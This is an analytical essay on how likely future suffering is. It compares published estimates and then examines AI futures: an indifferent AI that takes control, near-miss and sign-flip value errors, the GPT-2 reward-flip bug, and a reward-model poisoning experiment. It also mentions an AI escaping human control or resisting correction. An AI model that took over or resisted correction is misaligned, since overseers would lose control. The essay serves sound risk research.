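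He added that the expected value may be less evenly balanced, because a few unlikely but extreme futures could dominate it, and very good futures are plausibly more likely than very bad ones. One contributor to *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* agrees and concludes that human survival has positive expected value. Someone with this view can believe that a net-negative future is about as likely as not and still expect more happiness than suffering overall.

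Stafforini said in the same discussion that he put very little weight on his old answers and no longer endorsed either the 1% or the 99%. Two months later, he gave the original wording 10% in an updated list. He rated the resilience of this number as "highish", meaning he did not expect more thought to change it much. He did not publish a replacement for the 99%.

The exchange involves three meanings, although it is usually described as involving two. Stafforini's 99% was for his second proposition, that there would be more suffering after settlement than before it. Tomasik's 71% was for the proposition that there would be more suffering with settlement than without it. Stafforini's proposition would be true and Tomasik's false if aliens would otherwise arrive and cause more suffering than settlers from Earth. Suffering would rise after settlement, but settlement would prevent more than it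 caused. An optimist about the future can therefore consistently give 99% to Stafforini's proposition while a pessimist gives 71% to Tomasik's.

The wording explains only a small part of the disagreement. A credence of 71% means odds of about 2.4 to 1 in favour, and 1% means odds of 99 to 1 against, so the original answers differed by a factor of about 240. If Tomasik's answer to Stafforini's question is roughly even odds, the factor falls to about 100. Stafforini's later move to 10%, or 9 to 1 against, reduces it to 9. Clarifying the phrase therefore removed a factor of about 2.4, while Stafforini's change of mind removed a factor of 11. The two also disagreed about whether the future would be good, and they still do, though by less.

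One credence rose from 1% to 10% between 2015 and 2020, although nothing happened in those years that could have shown whether a settled galaxy would be full of suffering. This is also a reason to treat the other estimates with caution.

### From "if settlement happens" to "will happen"

Most of these figures apply only if someone settles space. The same lists give each person's credence that intelligence from Earth will colonise the entire galaxy. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of how likely each person thinks it is that a galaxy-wide civilisation will exist and contain more suffering than happiness.

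| | Colonises the galaxy | Net negative if settlement happens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | 50% | Just under 50% | Just under 25% |
| Dickens, 2017 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Stafforini, 2020 | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |

The last column assumes that settling the whole galaxy is as likely to turn out badly as settling any part of space, and it leaves out smaller settlements. None of the three published these products, and Dickens wrote in 2020 that the 2017 answers no longer fully matched his views. Still, the highest and lowest estimates are further apart in this column than in the conditional figures. Tomasik's probability that settlement turns out net negative, if it happens, is five times Stafforini's, but his probability of a net-negative galaxy is about sixteen times Stafforini's because he also considers settlement much more likely. Stafforini thinks humanity may well die out first, and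 in 2015 put the risk of that happening this century alone at about 20%.

Dickens's 2020 estimate of 1 in 3 needs no such adjustment, since it isn't conditional on settlement, but it is harder to interpret. It belongs to a set of four outcomes:

- A fast existential catastrophe: 1 in 2
- A long-lasting civilisation that is net negative or only weakly net positive: 1 in 3
- A civilisation that does something fairly good but far from the best it could: 1 in 6
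- A civilisation that achieves its potential: 1 in 50

These add up to 102%, which Dickens left unadjusted to avoid suggesting too much precision. If there is no fast catastrophe, the second outcome has a probability of about 64%. But the estimate doesn't separate "net negative" from "only weakly net positive", so the chance of a net-negative future could be anywhere from zero to the full third. It also covers civilisations that never leave Earth. Dickens thinks wild animals' suffering could outweigh human happiness on a single planet, and such a future could be net negative without involving astronomical suffering.

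### Anthis's scores

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, lists 23 arguments about the expected value of human expansion instead of stating a credence. Six favour a positive value, such as the long decline of violence, disease and poverty. Six favour a negative one, including humanity's record of harming animals and the possibility that future agents will threaten to torture simulated minds to extort resources. The other eleven could count either way. One of these is that suffering may be easier to produce than happiness, because a mind needs many things to go right to flourish, and a single failure can make it suffer.

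The procedure has three steps:

1. Give each argument a score for how strongly it supports a positive or a negative expected value. Where the same evidence supports several arguments, divide it among them so that it doesn't count twice.
2. Decide what the scores mean. On a linear scale, a score of 4 is twice as strong as a 2. On a logarithmic scale, each extra point multiplies the strength.
3. Combine the scores into a total, then repeat with other methods and other people's scores.

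Across these methods, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. Anthis advises readers to take all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

Anthis's percentages are shares of scoring methods, so the first two can't be added to get a 70% chance of a bad future, even though that would match Tomasik's number. Suppose three arguments score +3, +3 and −5. On a linear scale the total is +1, which is weakly positive. On a logarithmic scale where each point multiplies the strength by ten, the total is 1,000 + 1,000 − 100,000 = −98,000, which is overwhelmingly negative. With these same scores, someone who tries seven linear methods and three logarithmic ones gets a positive result 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time if they try three linear and seven logarithmic. Turning the shares into probabilities would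 require a credence that each method is the right one, and Anthis doesn't give any.

Each total is also a judgement about expected value. As with Caviola and Saad's welfare ratings, this can be negative even if a good future is more likely than a bad one. One of the 23 arguments concerns what the universe would contain if humans didn't expand, including wild animals and alien civilisations. The comparison therefore covers more than happiness and suffering in the settled future, and part of the question resembles Tomasik's.

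The method is better at showing where someone's opinion comes from. A reader who disagrees can change the score for one argument and see how the total changes. Anthis's own scores almost never support the belief that expansion is highly positive, whatever the method. Anthis sets one unit of disvalue equal to one unit of value, so that result doesn't depend on giving suffering extra weight.

### Two comparisons with extinction

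Daniel argues in a 2017 talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Both texts come from the same organisation, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

DiGiovanni's remark compares only the worst s-risks with extinction from any cause, including pandemics and wars, while Daniel's compares all s-risks with extinction from AI alone. Both statements would be true if, to use invented figures, AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, other causes added 5%, some s-risk had a 7% chance of occurring, and the worst kinds had a 0.3% chance. Both would still be true if all four numbers were a thousand times smaller, so the statements rule out little about how likely these outcomes are.

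Daniel first points out that people tend to underestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened, because they judge likelihood partly by how easily they can recall an example. Daniel's main argument is that s-risks require only superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can feel, which people worried about AI already take seriously, and don't require anyone to want suffering. For example, the first sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate, so people could make large numbers of them suffer without noticing. Daniel concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

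That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Two outcomes can depend on the same technology and still differ greatly in probability if one of them needs more to happen. An AI that escapes human control could kill everyone without being sentient or creating sentient minds. To cause an s-risk, it would also have to create sentient minds, in vast numbers, and make them suffer severely. If each of these three steps has a 50% chance given the ones before, an s-risk from this route is an eighth as likely as the loss of control, and if each has a 10% chance, it is a thousandth as likely. S-risks could also come about while humans remain in control, which raises the total probability, but the talk includes no estimate of how much.

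DiGiovanni gives general reasons for and against expecting s-risks. There is no direct evidence of them so far, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. But technological progress could make space settlement possible and give powerful agents far greater means of causing suffering, whether or not they want to. DiGiovanni's case for working on s-risks requires only that the worst outcomes are likely enough to matter in practice, which is a much weaker claim than Daniel's.

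### Questions that forecasters can answer

Forecasting platforms score predictions once the outcome is known. No one could settle a question about the total suffering of a galactic civilisation in time to score the answers, so forecasters have more reason to work on risks that would become apparent within decades.

Forethought's *Better Futures* distinguishes the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century ("Surviving") from the expected value of the future if humanity survives ("Flourishing"). For Surviving, it cites a survey of AI researchers and two forecasting projects. Flourishing is closer to the subject of s-risks, but a low value could mean a merely dull future or a mixture of wonderful and terrible outcomes.

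Surveys often combine outcomes that an estimate of s-risks would need to separate. Dickens cites a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI experts gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" result from AI. Extinction and a galaxy full of suffering would both qualify, even though they have opposite effects on total suffering, at least if nothing sentient replaces humanity.

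Dickens also polled an effective altruism Facebook group and got 12 responses. On average, respondents gave a 19% chance that humanity achieves its long-term potential and a 39% chance that civilisation lasts and avoids dystopia but never achieves that potential. The remaining 42% covers extinction, collapse and dystopia together, so the poll can't show how likely respondents thought dystopia was. On every question, at least one person answered 0.1% or less and at least one answered 90% or more.

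In the comments on the essay, Stefan Schubert reported a different kind of survey. Participants rated how good the world would become if humanity survived for a very long time, on a scale from 1 (much worse than now) through 4 (about as good) to 7 (much better). The average was 4.48. The average doesn't show whether participants expected more happiness than suffering, because someone who thinks the present world is net negative could expect it to improve slightly but remain net negative.

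More recent figures have similar gaps. Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey gives the share of experts who expected digital minds to have negative welfare on balance, not a probability of that outcome. Anthis's *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021, last updated March 2026) follows the example of Tomasik's and Stafforini's lists. It gives credences on dozens of subjects, including a 75% chance that humanity survives to 2100, but none on whether the future will contain more suffering than happiness.

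People could eventually check one related proposition on the lists, that the suffering of wild animals will be a mainstream moral issue by 2100. Tomasik gives this 15%, Dickens gave it 50%, and Stafforini raised his figure from 8% to 15% between 2015 and 2020, all assuming that biological humans still exist. Anthis's answer implies 45% if neither human-level AI nor a population collapse comes first. If concern for wild animals did become common, settlers would presumably be less likely to spread them to other planets. Nobody on these lists has estimated how much less likely, and such an estimate would have little bearing on digital minds.

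## Whether people's intentions make vast suffering unlikely

Stafforini was optimistic about the future mainly because he expected the agents shaping it to strongly prefer happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz develop this argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). It has four steps:

1. Future agents will have powerful tools and will use them to shape the world as they want.
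2. What they want for others will partly match what we would want after long reflection, or will concern things we are neutral about. It will rarely be the opposite of what we would want.
3. Minds that someone designs to be as happy or as miserable as possible will contain far more happiness or suffering per unit of resources than minds built for other work.
4. Far more resources will therefore go into deliberate happiness than into deliberate suffering, and this difference will probably outweigh the side effects of everything else.

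They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most moral views concerned with welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. Their conclusion doesn't require most futures to be good. In the worse futures they imagine, agents are selfish or pursue goals that mean nothing to us, but they spend little on producing suffering efficiently, so these futures are much closer to neutral than the good ones are.

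MacAskill makes a similar case in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He observes that most people want to improve their own lives and those of people around them. Few people want to do harm, and much harm is a side effect of other goals. The critique *Present day good intentions aren't sufficient* describes this argument as an asymmetry of intentions. MacAskill thinks the worst possible world would be much worse than the best would be good, but that the best is so much more likely that it matters more.

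Comparing only the best and worst futures leaves out everything in between. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best future is worth +100 and has a 1% chance, while the worst is worth −1,000 and has a 0.01% chance. Together they contribute +0.9 to the expected value. If every other future is worth −2, the total falls to about −1.1.

The argument also concerns the balance of happiness and suffering, so it can support a low probability of a net-negative future but not a low probability of vast suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will use 40 times as many resources for altruistic goals as for goals opposed to altruism. At that ratio, a civilisation that had the energy of the 10²⁰ stars that Bostrom estimates are reachable, and used 1% of it for altruism, would still use the energy of 25 quadrillion stars for cruelty.

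### Suffering as a by-product

People developed factory farming to produce meat, not to hurt animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that it harms animals more than it benefits people, and that some of the most discussed s-risks are similar side effects. Future agents might create sentient beings as tools, such as digital workers or simulated people for experiments, and these could far outnumber the agents.

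Brauner and Grosse-Holz see some reason to hope that such minds would fare better than animals. An animal can escape pain and prolong pleasure, so pain has to be more intense to teach it as much in less time. A single injury can also reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single success can increase it. Neither pressure applies to a mind that someone designs from scratch, and a designer with even slight concern for the mind would probably make its life pleasant if doing so took few resources.

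But designers often optimise for something else. Breeders selected chickens for meat, and many birds may spend their last two weeks in pain because their joints can't carry their weight. Developers could likewise select digital minds for performance and then use them in harsher conditions than those they were designed for. In an online discussion of this possibility, one of the two authors replied that such lives might still be good overall and added that they had never given this part of the essay much weight.

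The balance of happiness and suffering depends heavily on how much these tools suffer. Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on minds designed for happiness, 0.025% on minds designed for suffering, and 10% on sentient tools. If the tools suffer a thousandth as much per unit of resources as minds designed for suffering, total happiness exceeds total suffering by almost 30 to 1. If they suffer a tenth as much, suffering slightly exceeds happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect tools to suffer far less per unit of resources than minds designed for suffering, because a human body uses only about a fifth of its energy on the brain, and only a fraction of that on conscious experience.

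Agents' intentions may also have less influence than the argument assumes. Tomasik observes that humane values only mildly control the world today and would be surprised if they controlled it much more in the far future. Competition could favour agents who care only about their own expansion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply, following Christiano, that patient altruists would also gather resources, since they need power to do good later, and that a world government could end the competition.

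In a 2021 critique of their essay, DiGiovanni points out that an agent can be patient without being kind. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could plan for the very long term, and so could a dictator with access to life extension. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that patient altruists may not have time to outgrow everyone else if people make the most important decisions soon.

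Great wealth might still make people kinder, since those who have satisfied their own wants may spend more on others. Forethought finds little sign of this among today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some wants also have no natural limit, such as a wish to own as many galaxies as possible.

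Trade is a more promising answer to the problem of by-products. If most people hardly care how digital minds are treated, a minority who care a lot could pay them to treat the minds well, and the payment could be small if good treatment is cheap. But the minority would need something to trade, so this could fail if a few people held nearly all the power.

### Punishment, threats and cruelty

Some people want others to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such wishes are much rarer than kind ones, and note that societies ban hurting certain others but don't ban helping them. If 5% of a society wanted to torment some group and 95% objected, laws would usually keep the share who did so below 5%.

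Laws offer less protection when the majority approves of the suffering, as it may with punishment. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, which deliberately argues one side, lists retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, among the things that could affect the value of the future. A person can hold this view and be kind to everyone else. The amount of suffering would depend on how many beings a future society punished and for how long, and a society that could prevent most crimes might punish very few.

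Kindness can also increase suffering. DiGiovanni expects many future agents to value life for its own sake and to create more of it, including many miserable lives. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that these agents spread wildlife, or simulations of it, across a million planets like Earth, that alone adds one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering in expectation.

This affects a calculation that Brauner and Grosse-Holz make for people who care only about reducing suffering. It uses three inputs, which they call wild guesses:

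- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would want to help.
- If it does, agents spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving existing suffering.
- They spend 40 times as much on altruistic goals as on opposite ones.

About 5% of the resources spent on either kind of goal (20% × 25% × 97.5%) then relieves suffering, while 2.5% creates it, so human survival would reduce suffering twice as much as it increased it. DiGiovanni accepts the other inputs but thinks the ratio is at most 10 to 1, because agents who mean to help may spread suffering along with life. In that case, 4.5% relieves suffering and 10% creates it.

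The two effects are equal at a ratio of about 20 to 1, and there is little evidence for either side's number. The calculation also leaves out the suffering of new minds that agents create as tools. Including it would favour DiGiovanni's conclusion, unless those minds suffered very little.

Threats can cause suffering even if nobody wants it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. She may have to carry out the threat if he refuses. The more people care about suffering, the more others can gain by threatening to cause it.

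Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect threats to use few resources, because conflict is bad for everyone and agents would have good reason to cooperate. DiGiovanni replies that game theory offers several reasons why rational agents can fail to reach deals that would benefit all of them.

Forethought considers what would happen if agents used a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats. The result depends on how one adds up good and bad. If one totals them separately and limits how much the good can count, but not the bad, the future would probably be net negative. If one instead combines them before applying the limit, and the bad doesn't weigh much more heavily than the good, a very good future remains likely.

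### Whether good futures need more to go right

Many people think a very good future needs several things, such as pleasure, freedom, friendship, discovery and variety, and that losing any one of them would remove most of its value. DiGiovanni argues that intense suffering alone is enough to make a future very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of nothing but mindless pleasure, which seems good but not very good, with a world of nothing but intense pain, which seems very bad. One of the arguments that Anthis scored is a similar one about individual minds.

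If DiGiovanni is right, agents who try to create a good future and get some things wrong could produce little value and a lot of suffering. Suppose a future is great only if ten independent things go right, and each has an 80% chance. The chance that all ten go right is only about 11%. But the other 89% of futures need not be miserable, because a society can lack variety or discovery without anyone being in pain. To show that bad futures are likely, one also needs a reason to expect suffering when some of these things go wrong, such as the mistreatment of digital workers.

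Deliberate effort can also make an unlikely combination of conditions common. Forethought observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The number of conditions matters less if powerful agents know what they are and try to meet them.

People who value only happiness have another reply, since on their view bliss may be as simple to produce as agony. DiGiovanni accepts that the objection has less force for them, but thinks it still has some.

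### Why a poor future need not be a miserable one

In Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine how hard it is to reach a great future. They assign a value of 0 to human extinction with no valuable successor, and a value of 1 to the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes.

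MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it does, the future is worth less than 10% of the best feasible one. In *What We Owe the Future*, he had put that value below 1%. He raised his estimate closer to 10% because of arguments about moral agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, after further analysis.

These numbers are low because the target may be very narrow. The essays describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they choose, with minimal suffering among animals and digital minds. If total happiness is what matters, even this future misses nearly all the happiness that other galaxies could have supported.

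One simple model scores a future by multiplying several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores 0.03, about 6.5% of the 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile. But no future in the model can be net negative, because none of the factors is negative.

The same expected value can therefore go with very different probabilities of a net-negative future, as these invented cases show:

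| Possible futures after survival | Expected value | Chance of a net-negative future |
|---|---|---|
| All are worth 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 15% are worth 1, 80% are worth 0 and 5% are worth −1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 50% are worth 0.6 and 50% are worth −0.4 | 0.1 | 50% |

*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes the related point that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the present world. MacAskill expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones, so he thinks most of the shortfall is probably missing happiness.

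This affects how to read the essays' comparison with extinction. If survival is 80% likely and a surviving future would have 10% of the best feasible value, guaranteeing survival adds 20% × 10%, or 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much, but none of that gain has to come from preventing suffering.

### What past progress and past optimism can show

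Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite a long decline in cruelty and violence as a reason for hope. They also built a model that extrapolates from today's humans and animals, and its result depends on how much small animals count. In the model, settling space has positive expected value if beings are weighted by their number of neurons, but negative expected value if they are weighted by the square root of that number. A human has about 860,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly with 100,000, so one human counts as much as 860,000 flies under the first weighting but only about 930 under the second.

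Forethought doubts that past moral progress will continue automatically. We judge the past by modern values, so history will seem to have moved in the right direction whatever values it produced. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies that needed educated workers, and that pressure could disappear if machines do the work. Many improvements also happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

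DiGiovanni points out that a forecaster in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming. The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a broader version of this argument in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, with examples that include Germany in 1900 and the nineteenth-century campaigners for animals. In both cases, an informed observer could have found good reasons for hope but would not have foreseen what happened in the following decades.

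Examples chosen because they turned out badly can't show how often optimists are wrong, since pessimists have made bad forecasts too. But they do show that people can cause more suffering even as concern for others spreads, if their power grows faster than their concern. That is a reason to doubt any very low probability of vast suffering that is based mainly on the trend in people's values. *Present day good intentions aren't sufficient* also says it is plausible that predictions from this century will be almost useless after thousands or millions of years of change, which would undermine confident pessimism too.

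### What a probability of 1%, 10% or 50% requires

The probability of a net-negative future depends on who is in control and what usually happens under that kind of control. The table gives one invented set of beliefs for each probability, assuming that survivors settle space and that one unit of happiness outweighs one unit of suffering. All futures dominated by cruelty or carried-out threats count as net negative.

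| Belief | About 1% | About 10% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who care about others are in control | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that such a future is net negative | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Indifferent agents, or nobody, are in control | 4.5% | 18% | 55% |
| Chance that such a future is net negative | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| Cruelty or threats dominate | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

Someone who holds the beliefs in the first column has to be confident that caring agents will stay in control and will almost never overlook vast suffering. Factory farming makes the belief that they will almost never overlook it hard to defend. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz note, most people say they are concerned about farmed animals, but the average factory-farmed animal probably has a life that is bad on balance. If caring agents made a similar mistake in 5% of the futures they controlled, and the resulting suffering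 outweighed everything good in those futures, the total would rise from about 1% to almost 6%.

A person could also reach 1% by expecting indifferent agents to take over in 80% of futures but to create hardly any sentient beings, so that only 0.6% of those futures would be net negative. This person is pessimistic about who will be in control but gives the same probability as the optimist.

In the 10% and 50% columns, indifference accounts for most of the probability, about 7 of the 10 percentage points and 41 of the 50. A high estimate therefore requires believing that powerless minds usually fare badly when nobody in control cares about them, but not that many future agents will be cruel. If 40% of the indifferent futures in the last column were net negative, instead of 75%, the total would fall from about 50% to 31%.

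## How the probability changes between AI futures

Who controls the far future, and what they care about, may depend on the first AI systems that are far more capable than humans. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, treat such systems as a possible source of vast suffering and also as a possible means of preventing it. Four kinds of future cover most of the discussion:

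- **Indifferent AI:** one AI system takes control and pursues a goal that has nothing to do with human values.
- **Near miss:** one AI system takes control with goals that are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces at least some suffering.
- **Aligned AI:** one AI system, or a coordinated group of them, does what its makers intend.
- **Multipolar future:** several powerful agents, none dominant, compete or bargain.

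If these are the only possibilities and they don't overlap, the probability of an s-risk is

P(s-risk) = Σ P(future) × P(s-risk | future)

where the last term is the probability of an s-risk if that future comes about.

### An AI indifferent to human values

The standard toy example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik doubts that it would end suffering by killing everything that can suffer and filling space with inert objects. An AI capable of taking over would also need robots to mine, collect energy and run factories, and artificial scientists and engineers to design them. A much simpler system might need none of these, but Tomasik finds it hard to see how it could wipe out humanity.

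In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik argues that the AI would also have reasons to study ecosystems and brains. Some systems may be so complex that the only way to predict their behaviour is to simulate them step by step, a property the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. The AI might therefore need many detailed simulations. DiGiovanni suggests it could use them to predict what alien civilisations are like before meeting any. That could mean simulating evolution, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to spare the simulated animals from suffering.

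The AI's own parts could include Tomasik's suffering subroutines, programs that learn through something like pain. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), he imagines an AI trying to develop a better theory of physics. It divides the work among teams of programs, which compete for computing power by producing results. When one program makes a discovery, the news goes to its whole team and makes the steps that led to the discovery more likely in future. This resembles global workspace theory's account of the brain, in which unconscious processes compete for attention, and information becomes conscious when it wins and the brain broadcasts it widely.

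If such programs feel anything, what they feel might depend on how the AI motivates them. A discovery could bring extra pleasure to a program that is already content, or brief relief to one that is otherwise in constant discomfort. If both designs work equally well, an indifferent AI could choose either.

Alice, the sceptic in the dialogue, objects that all the parts of one AI serve the same goal, so they don't need the struggle that led animals to evolve pain. Tomasik replies that competition may be useful even within a single mind, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested about the brain, and that cooperating parts might also suffer. Alice also wonders whether exact mathematical methods could replace trial and error. Tomasik accepts that they might, but finds this hard to imagine for very specific problems that depend on a lot of data.

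Much of the disagreement is about what can suffer. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* describes humans and simpler programs as differing only in degree. Someone who thinks sentience requires something like an animal's brain will expect an indifferent AI to contain far fewer sufferers, perhaps none.

Tomasik also gives reasons why a paperclip maximiser might cause little suffering even if computers can feel. Once the factories exist, simple machines could run them by a fixed routine, with few accidents, no predators and no hunger. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that human consciousness accompanies new tasks that need concentration, and that very little would be new to a superintelligence. The simulations might also be crude. Simulating a planet in full physical detail would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so the AI would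 have to leave out most of the detail. But it might keep the detail in the parts that matter most, which could include the animals.

These points make it plausible that most of the AI's activity would be mindless, but a small remainder could still be enough for an s-risk. By Arbital's figures, minds running on one star's energy could match the suffering of all past animals within minutes. An AI that controlled 10²⁰ stars could devote one to research and planning and still have nearly all its energy for other uses. This future therefore avoids an s-risk only if the research and planning also involve almost no suffering.

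The AI's goal also matters. Tomasik thinks an AI that aims to minimise something, such as cancer, might cause less suffering than a friendly AI would. ignoranceprior and colleagues mention an AI that keeps humans as pets, which would be a disaster for humanity but wouldn't involve immense suffering.

### A near miss

Unlike an AI that cares only about paperclips, an AI with roughly human values has a particular reason to create beings like us, so its mistakes could affect enormous numbers of them. Tomasik gives two examples on the website Reducing Suffering.

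In the first, which he calls SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values and instructions to maximise them, but an error turns a plus into a minus. The AI then fills the galaxies it can reach with whatever humans consider worst. A more accurate description of human values would make the result worse. In the second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It might, for instance, simplify the minds to save computing power and produce vast numbers of people with severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

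A rough calculation shows why even a tiny chance of SignFlip could matter. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but a sign error would produce the full amount. If the chance of a sign error is one in 100,000, the expected harm is about ten times the greatest possible benefit. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall, since people who have it are the most likely to study such dangers. He is less sure that anyone should try to build that concern into an AI.

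Leaving suffering out of the AI's goals would remove this danger. After a sign error, an AI built to value only happiness would try to destroy happiness, but it would have no reason to create suffering. This wouldn't help with MisconfiguredMinds, where the trouble comes from trying to create happy minds.

DiGiovanni cites a small precedent for SignFlip, described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue pieces of text in a positive tone. The model's reward was higher for text that people would rate highly, minus a penalty for straying from natural language. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to produce text that people would rate poorly but that was still natural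 language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) adds that this happened however innocent the opening text was. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

People have questioned how much this case shows. A participant in the online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* points out that GPT-2 was far from a near-perfect AI and that its output was nowhere near as bad as possible. The same person expects that a coding AI with a flipped reward would write useless code and be mostly harmless. GPT-2 is a partial counterexample, since it remained fluent. Others argue that a team careful enough to align a powerful AI would surely catch such an obvious bug. Tomasik agrees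 that there are safeguards, such as having several teams describe the AI's goals independently. OpenAI's researchers did catch their bug, and the delay in catching it did no harm because a language model couldn't stop them from retraining it. A delay would be much riskier with an AI that could resist correction.

A literal sign error therefore seems unlikely, but an AI's values could also reverse in other ways. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment on reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. The reward models then came to prefer harmful answers over harmless ones on general questions too. This didn't happen when both answers in each pair were sound medical advice and the researchers marked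 the politer one as better. Language models trained on the same harmful pairs had a much weaker preference for harmful answers than the reward models did.

The experiment suggests that a small amount of bad data can reverse an AI's judgements even on subjects far from those in the data. However, the researchers supplied the harmful labels on purpose, and the reward models only chose between pieces of text. Their preference for bad medical advice is very different from a goal of filling space with suffering.

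Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse on the whole than complete misalignment. An AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough of human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate them whenever that was useful. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience so badly that they create hardly any. But Tomasik thinks SignFlip and more realistic errors like it could be bad enough to outweigh these possibilities, even if such errors are very unlikely.

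### An AI aligned with its makers

An AI that does exactly what its makers want can still cause vast suffering if they want the wrong things. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) gives the example of religious fundamentalists who use AI to punish sinners. Another example is an AI whose makers place no limits on what people may compute. If everyone received a share of the galaxy's computing power, even a few sadists could create an enormous number of victims. DiGiovanni adds that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually likely to seek and gain power. Better alignment would give such people more reliable control over the AI they build.

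Kind makers could also cause suffering if they care too much about efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI maximising happiness minus suffering can build simulated paradises worth 10 million units of happiness, but that the most efficient method causes 1,000 units of suffering. A humane method would avoid the suffering but use up 0.1% of the resources, giving up 10,000 units of happiness. The AI would choose the more efficient method. *Suffering focused AI safety* compares this recklessness to that of a paperclip maximiser, although the AI would have preferred to avoid the suffering if that had taken no extra resources.

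The risk also depends heavily on which beings the makers' values cover. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) worry that an AI aligned with today's values could expand factory farming, spread wild animals or create suffering digital minds, and could make these practices permanent. Lukas Gloor, who has written several of the main analyses of s-risks from AI, thinks it is dangerous to give an AI a fixed definition of suffering too early. If the definition left out simple, insect-like digital minds, the AI would keep ignoring them even if people later came to care about them. An AI with random goals would ignore them too, but it might create fewer of them than an AI serving human preferences, because humans like nature, games and stories with characters.

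80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues for pessimism from history. Almost every past society committed atrocities without recognizing them as such, so the essay argues it would be suspicious if all such atrocities had ended thirty years ago.

An AI with some compassion could avoid a lot of suffering while giving up little of what it otherwise wanted. Gloor expects it to run fewer or less detailed simulations and to accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier. People who remained in control could also notice and correct mistakes, which they couldn't do with an AI they no longer controlled.

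Tomasik has tried to compare an aligned AI with an indifferent one using numbers he calls made up. The numbers are in arbitrary units, and negative values mean suffering caused.

| Source | Indifferent AI | AI with human values |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme behaviour that humans would avoid | −10 | – |
| Expanding the universe by unknown physics | −100 | −70 |
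| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals and simulated nature | – | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The largest item in the second column is simulations that people would want to run, such as violent games with conscious monsters. It also covers suffering that nobody notices, like that of an insect caught by a spider on the ceiling of a simulated party. Tomasik doesn't think most such simulations would contain intense suffering, but there could be very many of them.

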